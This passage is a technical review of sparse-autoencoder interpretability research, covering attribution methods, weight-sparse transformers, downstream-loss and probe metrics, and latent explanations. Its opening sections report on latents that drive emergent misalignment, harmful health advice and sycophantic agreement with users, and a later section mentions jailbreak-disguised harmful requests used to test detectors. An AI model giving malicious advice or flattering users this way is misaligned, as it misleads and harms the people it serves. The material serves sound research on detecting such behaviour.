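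The team also tried ranking latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100. A person reading that list might have noticed the problem, but testing whether a latent caused the behaviour still required knowing what the behaviour was.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Several of them relate to the persona of a helpful assistant and are causally linked to aligned behaviour. Fine-tuning on bad advice thus seems to weaken the assistant persona as well as strengthen the toxic one.

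### Attribution in a single model

Comparing two models requires a version of the model from before the problem appeared, and the latents that change most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) instead applied the gradient method from the GPT-2 experiments to whole responses.

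They sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt from one model, one with the unwanted behaviour and one without. For each response, they estimated how much each latent direction d_i contributed at token t of the prompt:

δ = −(g_t · d_i)((a_t − ā) · d_i)

Here a_t is the activation vector, ā is its average over many prompts, and g_t is the gradient of the response's loss with respect to a_t. The loss is lower when the response is more probable. Suppose the activation is 3 units above its average along d_i, and the gradient in that direction is −0.2. Then δ is 0.6, so returning the activation to its average along d_i should raise the loss by about 0.6. The researchers averaged δ over the prompt's tokens, then subtracted the result for the good response from the result for the bad one.

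Measuring each effect directly would take a separate run of the model for each of about 2 million latents. The formula needs only the gradient and the decoder directions, but it is inaccurate when the gradient changes a lot between a_t and the average. It uses the dictionary only as a list of promising directions and ignores the encoder and TopK, so a latent can score highly on a token where the dictionary would not have activated it.

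The researchers tested the method with 35 pairs of responses on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, and with 148 pairs on a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't. In both cases, the method's top 100 latents included more that could steer a model towards or away from the behaviour than the top 100 chosen by change in activation.

Of all the latents tested, the same one produced the largest increase in both cases, raising misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent when used for steering. The researchers called it the "provocative" feature. It activates on heated political argument and promotes words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable". It is surprising that one direction leads both to malicious answers and to excessive agreement with a user, and the researchers did not explain how.

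### From latents to circuits

OpenAI acknowledged this gap in 2024, writing that a sparse autoencoder finds features at one point in the model and that much more work would be needed to understand how the model computes them and how later layers use them. Neither steering nor a larger dictionary at the same layer fills the gap. Steering involves changing an activation in the middle of the network and observing the output, which doesn't show the steps between.

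One option is to train dictionaries at many layers and trace the connections between their latents. An OpenAI team that again included Leo Gao objected in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) that such circuits can need thousands of latents and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain one behaviour. The circuits may also partly reflect the dictionary rather than the model. The team instead trained new language models designed to be easier to understand.

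Their method resembles TopK applied to weights. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero, so each neuron had only a few inputs and outputs. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the task loss within a target. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar training loss.

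The 2024 dictionaries don't show the whole process behind a prediction. The quotation latent in GPT-2, for example, shows that the model represents being inside a quotation and that this makes a closing mark more likely. In the sparse model, the researchers could trace the complete circuit for closing strings, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the earliest MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Much later in the model, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction.

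One model computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. From their understanding of this circuit, the researchers predicted that the average would become too small in a long list, and that the model would then close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

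OpenAI released the weights of these models, so outsiders could examine them in ways the GPT-4 viewer doesn't allow. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in one of them could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers consider them unlikely ever to reach the frontier. The researchers could not yet scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. The models' circuits for harder tasks still contain neurons with several meanings.

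To study an existing model, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each step. Each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried that change across the bridge, the existing model's probability of choosing the other mark rose sharply. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models. For frontier models, the researchers suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow, important set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal.

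## Downstream loss as a measure of what the dictionary misses

Every reconstruction leaves out part of the activation vector. Normalised MSE measures how large the missing part is, but not whether the language model was using it. Gao and colleagues therefore made downstream loss the first of their four quality metrics. They ran the language model up to the dictionary's layer and replaced each residual stream vector x with its reconstruction x̂. They then ran the remaining layers on x̂ and measured how much worse the predictions became.

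One way to measure this is cross-entropy, the loss that language models are trained on. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Even the unaltered model has a cross-entropy well above zero, so the researchers report the increase:

Δ = CE(with x̂) − CE(with x)

They also used the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence, which compares the two models' whole predictions:

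KL = Σ_v p_v ln(p_v / q_v)

Here p_v is the probability that the original model gives to token v, and q_v is the probability after the replacement. Suppose the original model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the altered model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is correct, the cross-entropy is the same for both models, but the KL divergence is 0.42. KL divergence therefore reflects changes in the model's behaviour even when they don't affect how well it predicts the correct token.

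### Why equal errors can do unequal harm

Later layers respond strongly to some directions in the residual stream and weakly to others. Suppose they raise a certain token's logit by 2 for every unit along one direction and do not respond to a second direction. An error of length 0.5 along either direction has a squared error of 0.25, but an error along the first changes the logit by 1, and therefore the token's odds by a factor of about 2.7, while an error along the second has no effect.

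Gao and colleagues found cases in GPT-2 small where a lower reconstruction error came with more harm to predictions. In the last two layers, the reconstruction error falls, but replacing the activations harms predictions more than in any earlier layer. The first token of a sequence has a lower normalised MSE than other tokens, yet in most layers replacing its activation with the reconstruction raises the loss more. Attention heads seem to attend to this token's unusually long activation vector when nothing else in the text is relevant to them, so a small relative error in it can disturb predictions at many later positions.

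*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests handling this signal separately by removing the direction along which the activations vary most, training the autoencoder on the rest, and adding the removed component back before the language model continues. The error on the rest fell in every model tested, by 0.8 to 33.9 per cent. On GPT-2, about 84 per cent of the improvement came from ordinary tokens, so the dominant direction had been making the dictionary worse even on tokens that don't attract heavy attention. OpenAI scales every vector to length 1, which reduces the first token's weight in training but doesn't remove the dominant direction.

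Squared error is still a good guide to downstream loss within a single training recipe, but not between recipes. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and varied only the size of the dictionary, both Δ and the KL divergence followed a clean power law in the MSE. But at an L0 of 128 on GPT-2 small, a TopK autoencoder had a lower downstream loss than a ReLU, Gated or ProLU autoencoder with the same MSE, so TopK's advantage was larger on downstream loss than on reconstruction error. The GPT-4 runs, which the researchers trusted less, gave the same result.

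OpenAI's researchers did not explain why TopK's errors raise downstream loss less. Activation shrinkage may be one reason, because refining the values of the active latents also narrowed the gap between ReLU and TopK on Δ. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) independently found the same ordering, with KL divergence for ReLU and Gated autoencoders more than twice that for TopK at every sparsity tested.

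### Two scores for one dictionary

A value of Δ is hard to judge on its own, so researchers often convert it to a percentage. They set the activation to zero, measure how high the loss goes, and calculate how much of that damage the reconstruction avoids:

fidelity = 1 − (CE(with x̂) − CE(with x)) / (CE(with 0) − CE(with x))

OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary scores 98.2 per cent on this zero-ablation scale, but Gao and colleagues gave the figure only in a footnote, "for completeness", because they considered the scale misleading. In the main text, they reported that GPT-4 running on the dictionary's reconstructions has the same loss as a language model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

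The two scores are compatible because zero is a very bad replacement for the residual stream. Zeroing the stream this late in the network deletes the token's identity and everything the earlier layers added to it.

Some invented numbers show how much this overstates the dictionary's quality. Suppose GPT-4's normal loss is 2 and its loss after zero-ablation is 12, slightly worse than giving each of 100,000 tokens the same probability. Ablation then raises the loss by 10, and a score of 98.2 per cent leaves 1.8 per cent of that increase, so Δ is 0.18. This lowers the probability of the correct token by about 16 per cent on average (as a geometric mean), which is a substantial drop for a strong language model. The table shows how the same Δ would score against milder baselines, such as replacing the activation with its average.

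| Loss with the baseline replacement (invented) | Damage from the baseline | Fidelity when Δ = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 98.2% |
| 5 | 3 | 94% |
| 2.6 | 0.6 | 70% |

A Δ of 1 would cut the probability of the correct token by almost two thirds, yet a dictionary with that Δ would still score 90 per cent against the worst of these baselines. Scores from different parts of a network are not comparable either, because zeroing the output of one MLP raises the loss much less than zeroing the whole residual stream.

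The scale is still used, for example in *ProtSAE* (2025), which trains autoencoders on protein language models and cites Gao and colleagues among its precedents. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) instead reports the loss in cross-entropy directly, alongside normalised MSE. The direct figure is harder to interpret but doesn't depend on a baseline.

### What a tenth of the compute means

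To calculate the compute-equivalent score, researchers need a scaling law for the language model, which gives loss as a function of pretraining compute. They find the amount of compute at which the law predicts the loss measured when the model runs on reconstructions, then divide that amount by the compute used to pretrain the model.

Developers lower a model's loss by training it with more compute, so converting the loss to compute shows how much the missing information matters. OpenAI's announcement described the result as performance equivalent to a model trained with "roughly 10x less compute". This score is also stricter than one based on zero-ablation, because returns to compute diminish and a small difference in loss between two strong models can correspond to a large difference in training compute.

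The result depends heavily on the scaling law. In the invented example, suppose the loss is 2 × c^−a, where c is the fraction of GPT-4's compute. A loss of 2.18 then corresponds to about 10 per cent of the compute if a = 0.037, 18 per cent if a = 0.05, and 6 per cent if a = 0.03. OpenAI could estimate its law because it had a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup. Outsiders don't have those models, so they cannot check the 10 per cent figure. They could calculate a similar score for an open family such as Pythia, which comes in many sizes.

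The altered GPT-4 may also have different abilities from a model trained with a tenth of the compute, even though their losses match. The smaller model would presumably be somewhat worse than GPT-4 at most things, whereas the altered GPT-4 keeps all its original weights and loses whatever depended on information missing from the reconstruction. An average rise in loss of 0.18 could come from a rise of 0.18 on every token, or from 1.8 on one token in ten and none on the others. If the affected tokens are the steps of a calculation, the model may lose an ability entirely while its average loss looks tolerable.

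Tests of particular abilities are rarer than loss figures. *Line of Sight* (2025) reports one for a model that handles both images and text. Its autoencoders had a zero-ablation score fairly competitive with those for text-only models. Substituting the reconstructions at the image tokens reduced accuracy on questions about images only slightly, but substituting them at every token reduced it to near chance, and the model stopped giving coherent answers. The researchers suspect this happened because they had trained the autoencoders mainly on captions with simple instructions, while the test used harder multiple-choice questions. If so, the autoencoders were adequate for text like their training data but failed on a different task, and average loss on text like the training data could not have revealed that failure.

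OpenAI's figure is similarly limited, because it describes GPT-4 only on 64-token passages. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) report in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that Anders and Bloom had already found that latents trained at one context length failed to generalise to longer ones. The score could therefore be worse on long documents. On short passages, more training would probably have improved it, though the irreducible term in the scaling laws suggests that some error would remain.

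### Comparing the errors with random ones

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee raised a more basic objection to training on squared error. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small with reconstructions, and separately with random points at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the next-token predictions much more. He called the errors pathological because training seemed to have made them small but unusually harmful.

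In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the experiment on about 2 million tokens and confirmed the difference, but argued that the random points were an unfair comparison. Gurnee's noise was isotropic (equally likely to point in any direction), whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Much of the noise therefore points in directions the model hardly uses.

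Their alternative baseline generated two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, then moved the original activation along the difference between them. An earlier baseline by Heimersheim and Mendel had moved it towards a single random vector, which partly subtracts the original activation and so causes extra damage. With the new baseline, most of the gap between the effects of reconstructions and random changes of the same length disappeared, and in layer 6 the effects were nearly the same. The match was worse in some other layers, which the researchers could not explain.

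This is a good reply to the claim that the errors are pathological, but it doesn't do much to reassure someone who wants to use the dictionary. Ideally, an autoencoder with limited capacity would keep what the model uses and drop the rest, so its errors would do less harm than realistic random changes. In layer 6, they do about as much harm. Both studies used GPT-2 small, so the comparison might differ for GPT-4.

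Engels and colleagues could predict about half of a sparse autoencoder's error vector, and more than 90 per cent of the variation in its length, from the original activation. They suggested that some of the remainder is "introduced error", which the autoencoder itself creates. An autoencoder could therefore score better on downstream loss by representing more of the model's features or by introducing less error.

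### Training on downstream loss

If squared error is an imperfect substitute for what researchers want, they can instead train the autoencoder to preserve the model's predictions. Braun and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, did this and called it end-to-end training. They inserted a ReLU autoencoder into GPT-2 small, froze the language model, and trained the autoencoder to minimise the KL divergence between the altered and original predictions, plus the usual L1 penalty. The loss has no term for how accurately the autoencoder reproduces the activation.

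At the same L0, the end-to-end autoencoders raised cross-entropy less than 45 per cent as much as ordinary ones did. The table below compares three layer 6 autoencoders with fairly similar downstream losses.

| What training minimises, besides the L1 penalty | L0 | Live latents | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL divergence and squared error at later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

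The ordinary autoencoder needed more than twice as many active latents as the one trained on KL alone. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but the extra compute does not explain its advantage, because larger dictionaries or twice the data did not noticeably improve the ordinary method.

However, an autoencoder can preserve the model's predictions while changing how the model computes them. Inserting an autoencoder trained on KL alone moved the activations in later layers much further from their original values than inserting an ordinary autoencoder did. Retraining from a different random start also gave quite different latents. Many sets of latents can evidently lead to the same output, and most of them presumably don't match the features the model uses. Braun and colleagues therefore tried the version in the table's last row. It kept activations in later layers about as close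 to the originals as the ordinary autoencoder did, and its latents were similar from one run to the next.

They also considered the objection from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. They replied that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it is right to optimise for that directly. This is a convincing reason to care about downstream loss. But the instability of the KL-only latents supports the objection, since a low KL divergence did not determine a single set of features. Lee and Heimersheim also found that moving an activation along the KL-only latents' directions changed GPT-2's output less than moving it along those of ordinary latents. One would expect the opposite, because the KL-only directions were chosen for their effect on the output.

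End-to-end training would also take a lot of compute for a dictionary of OpenAI's size, because every step has to run the later layers of the language model forwards and backwards, and researchers can't collect the activations once, shuffle them and reuse them for several dictionaries. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, used much less compute by training autoencoders on squared error as usual and switching to a mixture of squared error and KL divergence for only the last 25 million tokens. This reduced Δ by 20 to 50 per cent. On Gemma 2 2B, the method matched or beat full end-to-end training for TopK autoencoders with k of 40, 80 or 160, but was worse at k = 20.

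Karvonen also tried other corrections, such as small adapters placed after the autoencoder. Each worked on its own, but combining them with fine-tuning added little, so they seem to fix the same problem. More than half of the benefit came from rank-2 changes to the autoencoder's weight matrices, which are very simple changes for large matrices. Some of the downstream loss therefore doesn't come from missing features.

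A modest correction could raise OpenAI's compute-equivalent score of 10 per cent without adding any latents. In the invented example with a = 0.037, reducing Δ by 20 to 50 per cent would raise the score to between 15 and 30 per cent. Nobody has reported such a test on the GPT-4 dictionary. *ScopeSAE* (2026) sets up a version of fine-tuning that changes only the decoder, so each latent still activates on exactly the same tokens as before.

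A lower downstream loss also doesn't reliably give better latents. Karvonen ran his autoencoders through SAEBench, a set of tests of whether latents correspond to known concepts and can be used to change the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning TopK autoencoders improved some scores and lowered others. Autoencoders trained end to end from the start did notably worse than ordinary ones on several tests, despite a similar cross-entropy. Karvonen cautions that the tests favour latents that are easy to interpret, so the end-to-end autoencoders might be closer to the model's real computation and still score lower.

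## Probes for features the dictionary should contain

A dictionary could preserve GPT-4's predictions even if none of its latents matched a concept people recognise, so Gao and colleagues added a second metric, probe loss. For each of 61 properties of text that they thought a good dictionary might represent, they tested whether any one latent could separate texts with the property from texts without it.

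Most of the 61 tasks come from existing datasets. In 21 tasks, the property is a particular two-word phrase, such as "living room" or "blood pressure". Nine concern the language of a text and four the topic of a news story. Eight concern a person's sex or gender, whether they are alive, or whether they have one of six occupations. The other 19 include product reviews, toxic comments, grammar, moral judgments and science questions.

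### One classifier for each latent

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. The probes in this metric have only one input, the value z_i of latent i, and predict that the text has the property with probability

σ(w z_i + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

Fitting a probe means choosing the weight w and the offset b that give the lowest cross-entropy. The researchers fitted one for every latent and kept the best, so the score on a task is

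min over i, w and b of E[−y log σ(w z_i + b) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(w z_i + b))]

Here y is 1 if the text has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average over the examples. The final score is the average over the 61 tasks, and lower is better. In the June 2024 version, Gao and colleagues left out both minus signs, which would have rewarded the most confidently wrong probe. They corrected this in the ICLR version.

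Suppose the task is to recognise Portuguese, and 50 of 100 passages are in Portuguese. The table gives invented results for four latents, with values simplified to 0 or 1.

| Latent | Portuguese passages with value 1 | Other passages with value 1 | Lowest cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Portuguese, with some errors | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.33 |
| B: Brazilian Portuguese | 25 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.48 |
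| C: European Portuguese | 25 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.48 |
| D: unrelated | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0.69 |

For latent A, the best probe has w ≈ 4.4 and b ≈ −2.2. It gives Portuguese a probability of 0.9 when the latent is on and 0.1 when it is off, matching the true frequencies. Its cross-entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.33. Latent D is no better than always predicting 0.5. The dictionary's score on this task is 0.33, from latent A. Without A, the score would be 0.48, even though B and C together identify Portuguese perfectly.

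The metric uses each latent's value before TopK, so a latent can score well even if TopK would often discard it. k affects the score only through training. The metric takes little compute because each fit has only two parameters, even though scoring 16 million latents on 61 tasks requires about a billion fits.

### Results on GPT-2 small and GPT-4

On GPT-2 small, dictionaries with more latents generally had a lower probe loss. Raising k also helped at first, but the loss was worse at k = 512, where many latents become dense. TopK generally beat ReLU at the same sparsity, and both did substantially better than individual channels of the residual stream. Dictionaries for later layers did better than those for earlier ones.

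The researchers tracked the metric while training GPT-4 dictionaries of about 130,000, 1 million and 16 million latents. It improved during training, although the training loss does not include the 61 tasks. In the largest dictionary, latents suited to the tasks began to develop after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through the run. The dictionaries beat the baseline of 0.600 for residual stream channels.

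That baseline is easy to beat. On a task with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, guessing gives a loss of 0.693, so a loss of 0.600 means that single channels carry little information about these properties. Training found better directions than the model's own coordinates, but this comparison doesn't measure how close those directions are to the best available.

### What a low probe loss assumes

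Gao and colleagues described the metric's reliance on strong assumptions about which features are natural as a major limitation. If a dictionary has no latent for moral wrongness, it may have missed a feature, or GPT-4 may not represent moral wrongness as a single feature. The list of tasks also favours properties visible in the wording. Of the 61 tasks, 31 test for phrases, languages or base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A good average could therefore hide poor results on more abstract concepts.

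The metric also scores a dictionary on how well a single latent represents the whole concept. As the Portuguese example shows, this can penalise a dictionary for splitting a concept among several latents that each detect their part accurately. It can also penalise feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates instead of a general one on some of the cases the general latent should cover.

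Taking the best of millions of latents also gives large dictionaries an advantage. Suppose every latent is useless and independent of the others, and the same 1,000 examples are used to choose the best latent and to score it. By a standard approximation, the best of 768 latents will then seem to lower the cross-entropy by about 0.005, and the best of 16.8 million by about 0.015. With 100 examples, both figures would be about ten times as large. Scoring the chosen latent on new examples removes this bias, but a larger set of directions is still more likely to include one close to the right answer, even if they are all random.

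The GPT-4 training curves largely answer this objection for any single dictionary. Its encoder directions start out random and their number never changes, so the improvement during training must come from learning. But when dictionaries of different sizes are compared, some of the benefit of a larger n may still come from having more candidates.

The researchers also called the metric "quite noisy", so small differences in score between dictionaries mean little. They said that more and better tasks would help.

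### Dictionary latents against ordinary linear probes

Anyone who wants to detect a known property would normally train a linear probe on the whole activation vector x, without a dictionary. Its prediction is σ(v · x + c), where v has one weight for each entry of x. OpenAI's one-latent probes are a special case of this. Before TopK, the value of latent i is e_i · (x − b_pre), where e_i is its encoder direction, so

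w z_i + b = (w e_i) · x + (b − w e_i · b_pre)

The right-hand side is also a linear function of x, but its direction must be one of the n encoder directions. An ordinary linear probe with unlimited training data therefore does at least as well as the best latent. The dictionary might have an advantage when data are scarce or misleading, because an ordinary probe has hundreds or thousands of weights and may fit accidental patterns in its training examples.

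Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for such an advantage on 113 yes-or-no datasets, which include the same 21 phrases as OpenAI's list. They used Gemma-2-9B and public JumpReLU dictionaries with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a logistic classifier on them. This test favors the dictionary more than OpenAI's metric does, because the classifier can combine latents such as B and C.

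The baselines were five standard classifiers that read the activations directly, including logistic regression and a small neural network. The researchers trained all five, picked the one that did best on validation data, and tested it on new data. They then repeated this with the dictionary probes added to the choices and measured how much the test result changed. This procedure avoids the common mistake of trying many dictionaries and reporting whichever did best on the test data.

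They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average AUC fell slightly. The researchers expected no gain there, so they tried four harder conditions:

| Condition | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples |
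| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples |
| Wrong labels | 0 to 50 per cent of training labels flipped |
| Changed inputs | Test texts altered, for example by translation, on 8 tasks |

Dictionary probes gave no meaningful average improvement under any of these conditions. For wrong labels and changed inputs, where validation data predict test performance poorly, the researchers instead compared logistic regression with a single dictionary probe. They repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with TopK dictionaries, so the result is not specific to JumpReLU.

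In the "living room" task, a single latent in the Gemma dictionary detected the English phrase with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent doesn't activate on the French phrase. Such a latent would get an excellent score on OpenAI's phrase tasks. Some of GPT-4's latents do respond to one concept in several languages, but OpenAI didn't design the probe metric to distinguish them from latents that respond only to English wording.

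#### When the baseline is too weak

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for dictionary probes on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons. They used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. For their baseline, Bricken and colleagues likewise used each raw channel's highest value, which summarises a prompt poorly because individual channels have no particular meaning.

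Kantamneni and colleagues tried the method on 60 of their datasets. Dictionary probes that used the whole prompt beat last-token baselines on 19.6 per cent of datasets, compared with 2.2 per cent when they used only the last token. The researchers then trained a better baseline that also uses every token:

prediction = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), with a_t = softmax_t(x_t · q)

Here x_t is the activation at token t, and softmax turns the values x_t · q into positive weights that add up to 1. The probe learns q, which determines how much each token counts, and v, which measures the property. When both sides could choose between last-token and whole-prompt methods, the dictionary's win rate fell to 8.7 per cent. Much of its apparent advantage had come from using more tokens, which does not require a dictionary.

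### Whether better metrics mean more useful dictionaries

Gao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that much more work was needed to find out which metrics track usefulness in applications. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this for sparse probing by comparing eight architectures, from the original 2023 ReLU autoencoder to designs from the end of 2024, on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Two of the researchers, Subhash and Josh, concluded in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction loss may not be a great proxy for the tasks people care about. They added that newer architectures also bring no consistent improvement on most of the practical tasks in SAEBench.

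The evidence on dictionary size is also less favourable than OpenAI's. In the Gemma-2-9B experiments, the number of latents made little difference to probe performance, though a higher L0 helped. One possible reason is that a probe using 16 or 128 latents can make up for the lack of a single perfect latent.

But some single-latent tests also show a plateau. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found that on Gemma-2-2B, the existing dictionary methods it tested largely stopped improving between about 16,000 and 524,000 latents. The paper's own method, BeFOND, kept improving over that range. BeFOND adjusts all the latents together over several steps instead of using an encoder. When one latent accounts for part of the activation, latents with overlapping directions become less active, which addresses the double counting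 that a one-step encoder cannot fully avoid.

With 524,000 latents, BeFOND matched Google's public dictionaries on sparse probing after training on about 6 million tokens, while Google's were trained on 8 billion. This suggests that the plateau comes at least partly from how dictionaries are trained and read, and that better ones are possible. The competing methods were also dictionaries, so the result does not overturn the negative findings of 2025. BeFOND would have to beat a well-tuned linear probe to do that.

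### Detecting harmful requests

In results published in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether dictionary probes could detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They expected the probes to do well on unfamiliar prompts, since a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on coincidences in its training data.

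The researchers trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different sources. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. They also made some harmful-looking requests innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The jailbreaks and innocuous instructions in the test did not appear in training.

An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single latent could not fit the training data, but about 20 latents together could. Those latents also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but were clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

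The team could not tell whether the dictionary had failed to learn the concept or whether Gemma has no single concept of harmful intent. But they also trained a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstructions, and it did worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe trained on the original activations. That probe could use everything in the reconstruction, so its lower score can't be due to the concept being spread over many latents, and the dictionary must have lost some relevant information.

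After these results and similar ones from other groups, the team gave fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They thought the method was unlikely to transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in it, though they did not call it useless.

### Known concepts and unknown ones

In a discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected to this kind of test, arguing that even a dictionary that decomposed activations perfectly might not give better sparse probes than an ordinary classifier. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether a dictionary has found the model's concepts.

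Commenters on the post by Subhash and Josh gave reasons why a probe on a perfect dictionary's latents could still do worse than an ordinary probe. The experiments used one layer for every task, and the model might represent some concepts more clearly at another. A complicated property might also consist of more simple features than a sparse probe is allowed to use. In both cases, an ordinary probe can combine hundreds of weak clues. These are good reasons not to treat the results as conclusive about whether latents match the model's features, but the ordinary probe still works better as a detector.

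Neel Nanda, a co-author of both studies, replied to Marks that he would have been content with dictionaries that performed almost as well as linear probes. He took the large gap as a sign that the dictionaries had not learned the right concepts. He also said that probing was only one of several reasons he had changed his mind, and that most of the promising uses he saw were in discovering things and generating hypotheses.

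Both studies produced some evidence for that use. DeepMind's researchers noticed that one of the best latents for separating their harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so they corrected the data. The correction probably also helped the linear probe, which would otherwise have learned the same shortcut. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for full stops that separated human from AI-written text in one dataset with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI text more often ended with a full stop.

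They also found a latent that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard grammar dataset labels as correct. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and the result differed from the dataset's label for a quarter of them. On those sentences, the single latent matched the vote more often than a probe with 128 latents did, and far more often than logistic regression on the activations. However, all three methods had about the same overall accuracy.

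These discoveries did not strictly require a dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Logistic regression also picked out the wrongly labelled sentences. But Subhash and Josh found it much easier to work with latents that already had descriptions, and suspected the ordinary method would miss a shortcut that was only the second or third most important clue.

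The probing results are therefore the strongest evidence against using a dictionary to detect a concept that already has labelled examples. They are much less informative about finding concepts that nobody has thought to label, which is closer to how OpenAI found the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o. OpenAI's probe metric can't measure how well a dictionary does this either, because people chose all 61 of its concepts.

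Marks sees most of the value in a third use, controlling a known concept without labelled examples that isolate it. He and his colleagues had earlier removed gender cues from a classifier of biographies by having people judge which latents were about gender, whereas an ordinary probe would have needed gender labels. But deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, and Marks said this made him less confident that using latents would succeed on harder cases.

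## Explaining latents and measuring the effects of removing them

Gao and colleagues compute probe loss by choosing a concept and searching for a latent that matches it. For their third metric, explainability, they take a latent and search for a simple description of when it activates. Their fourth, ablation sparsity, measures how many of the language model's predictions change when they set the latent to zero.

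### Precision and recall

An explanation of a latent predicts where it will activate, and it can fail by predicting too much or too little. Two ratios measure these failures:

precision = correctly predicted activations / all predicted activations

recall = correctly predicted activations / all real activations

Gao and colleagues illustrate the difference with a case from Bills and colleagues, an OpenAI team that used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 in 2023. The feature in question activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". Suppose that 10 million tokens of text contain the word "stop" 1,000 times, 70 of them after "don't" and 30 after "can't". Three possible explanations then compare as follows:

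| Explanation | Predicted activations | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% |
| "don't stop" | 70 | 70 | 100% | 70% |
| "don't stop" or "can't stop" | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

The first explanation is wrong nine times out of ten, but it got a high score from Bills and colleagues' method. In that method, GPT-4 uses the explanation to predict how active the feature is at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Researchers usually test on a mixture of random passages and the passages with the highest activations. The explanation "stop" scores well on the highest-activation passages because they all contain the word in the right context. It would fail on other uses of "stop", but the word occurs only once in 10,000 tokens in this example, so a few random passages will probably contain none.

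The same score becomes more misleading as dictionaries grow and their latents become more specific. Suppose a latent in a larger dictionary activates only on the 10 of the 1,000 occurrences that are in song lyrics. The explanation "stop" still has a recall of 100 per cent and scores well, but its precision falls to 1 per cent. Finding the false predictions requires GPT-4 to simulate the latent on every token of a large amount of ordinary text, which takes an extremely large amount of compute.

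In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues had already found that their explanations scored significantly lower on random passages alone than on the usual mixture. Their dictionaries still beat the baselines on random passages, especially in early layers.

### Neuron to Graph

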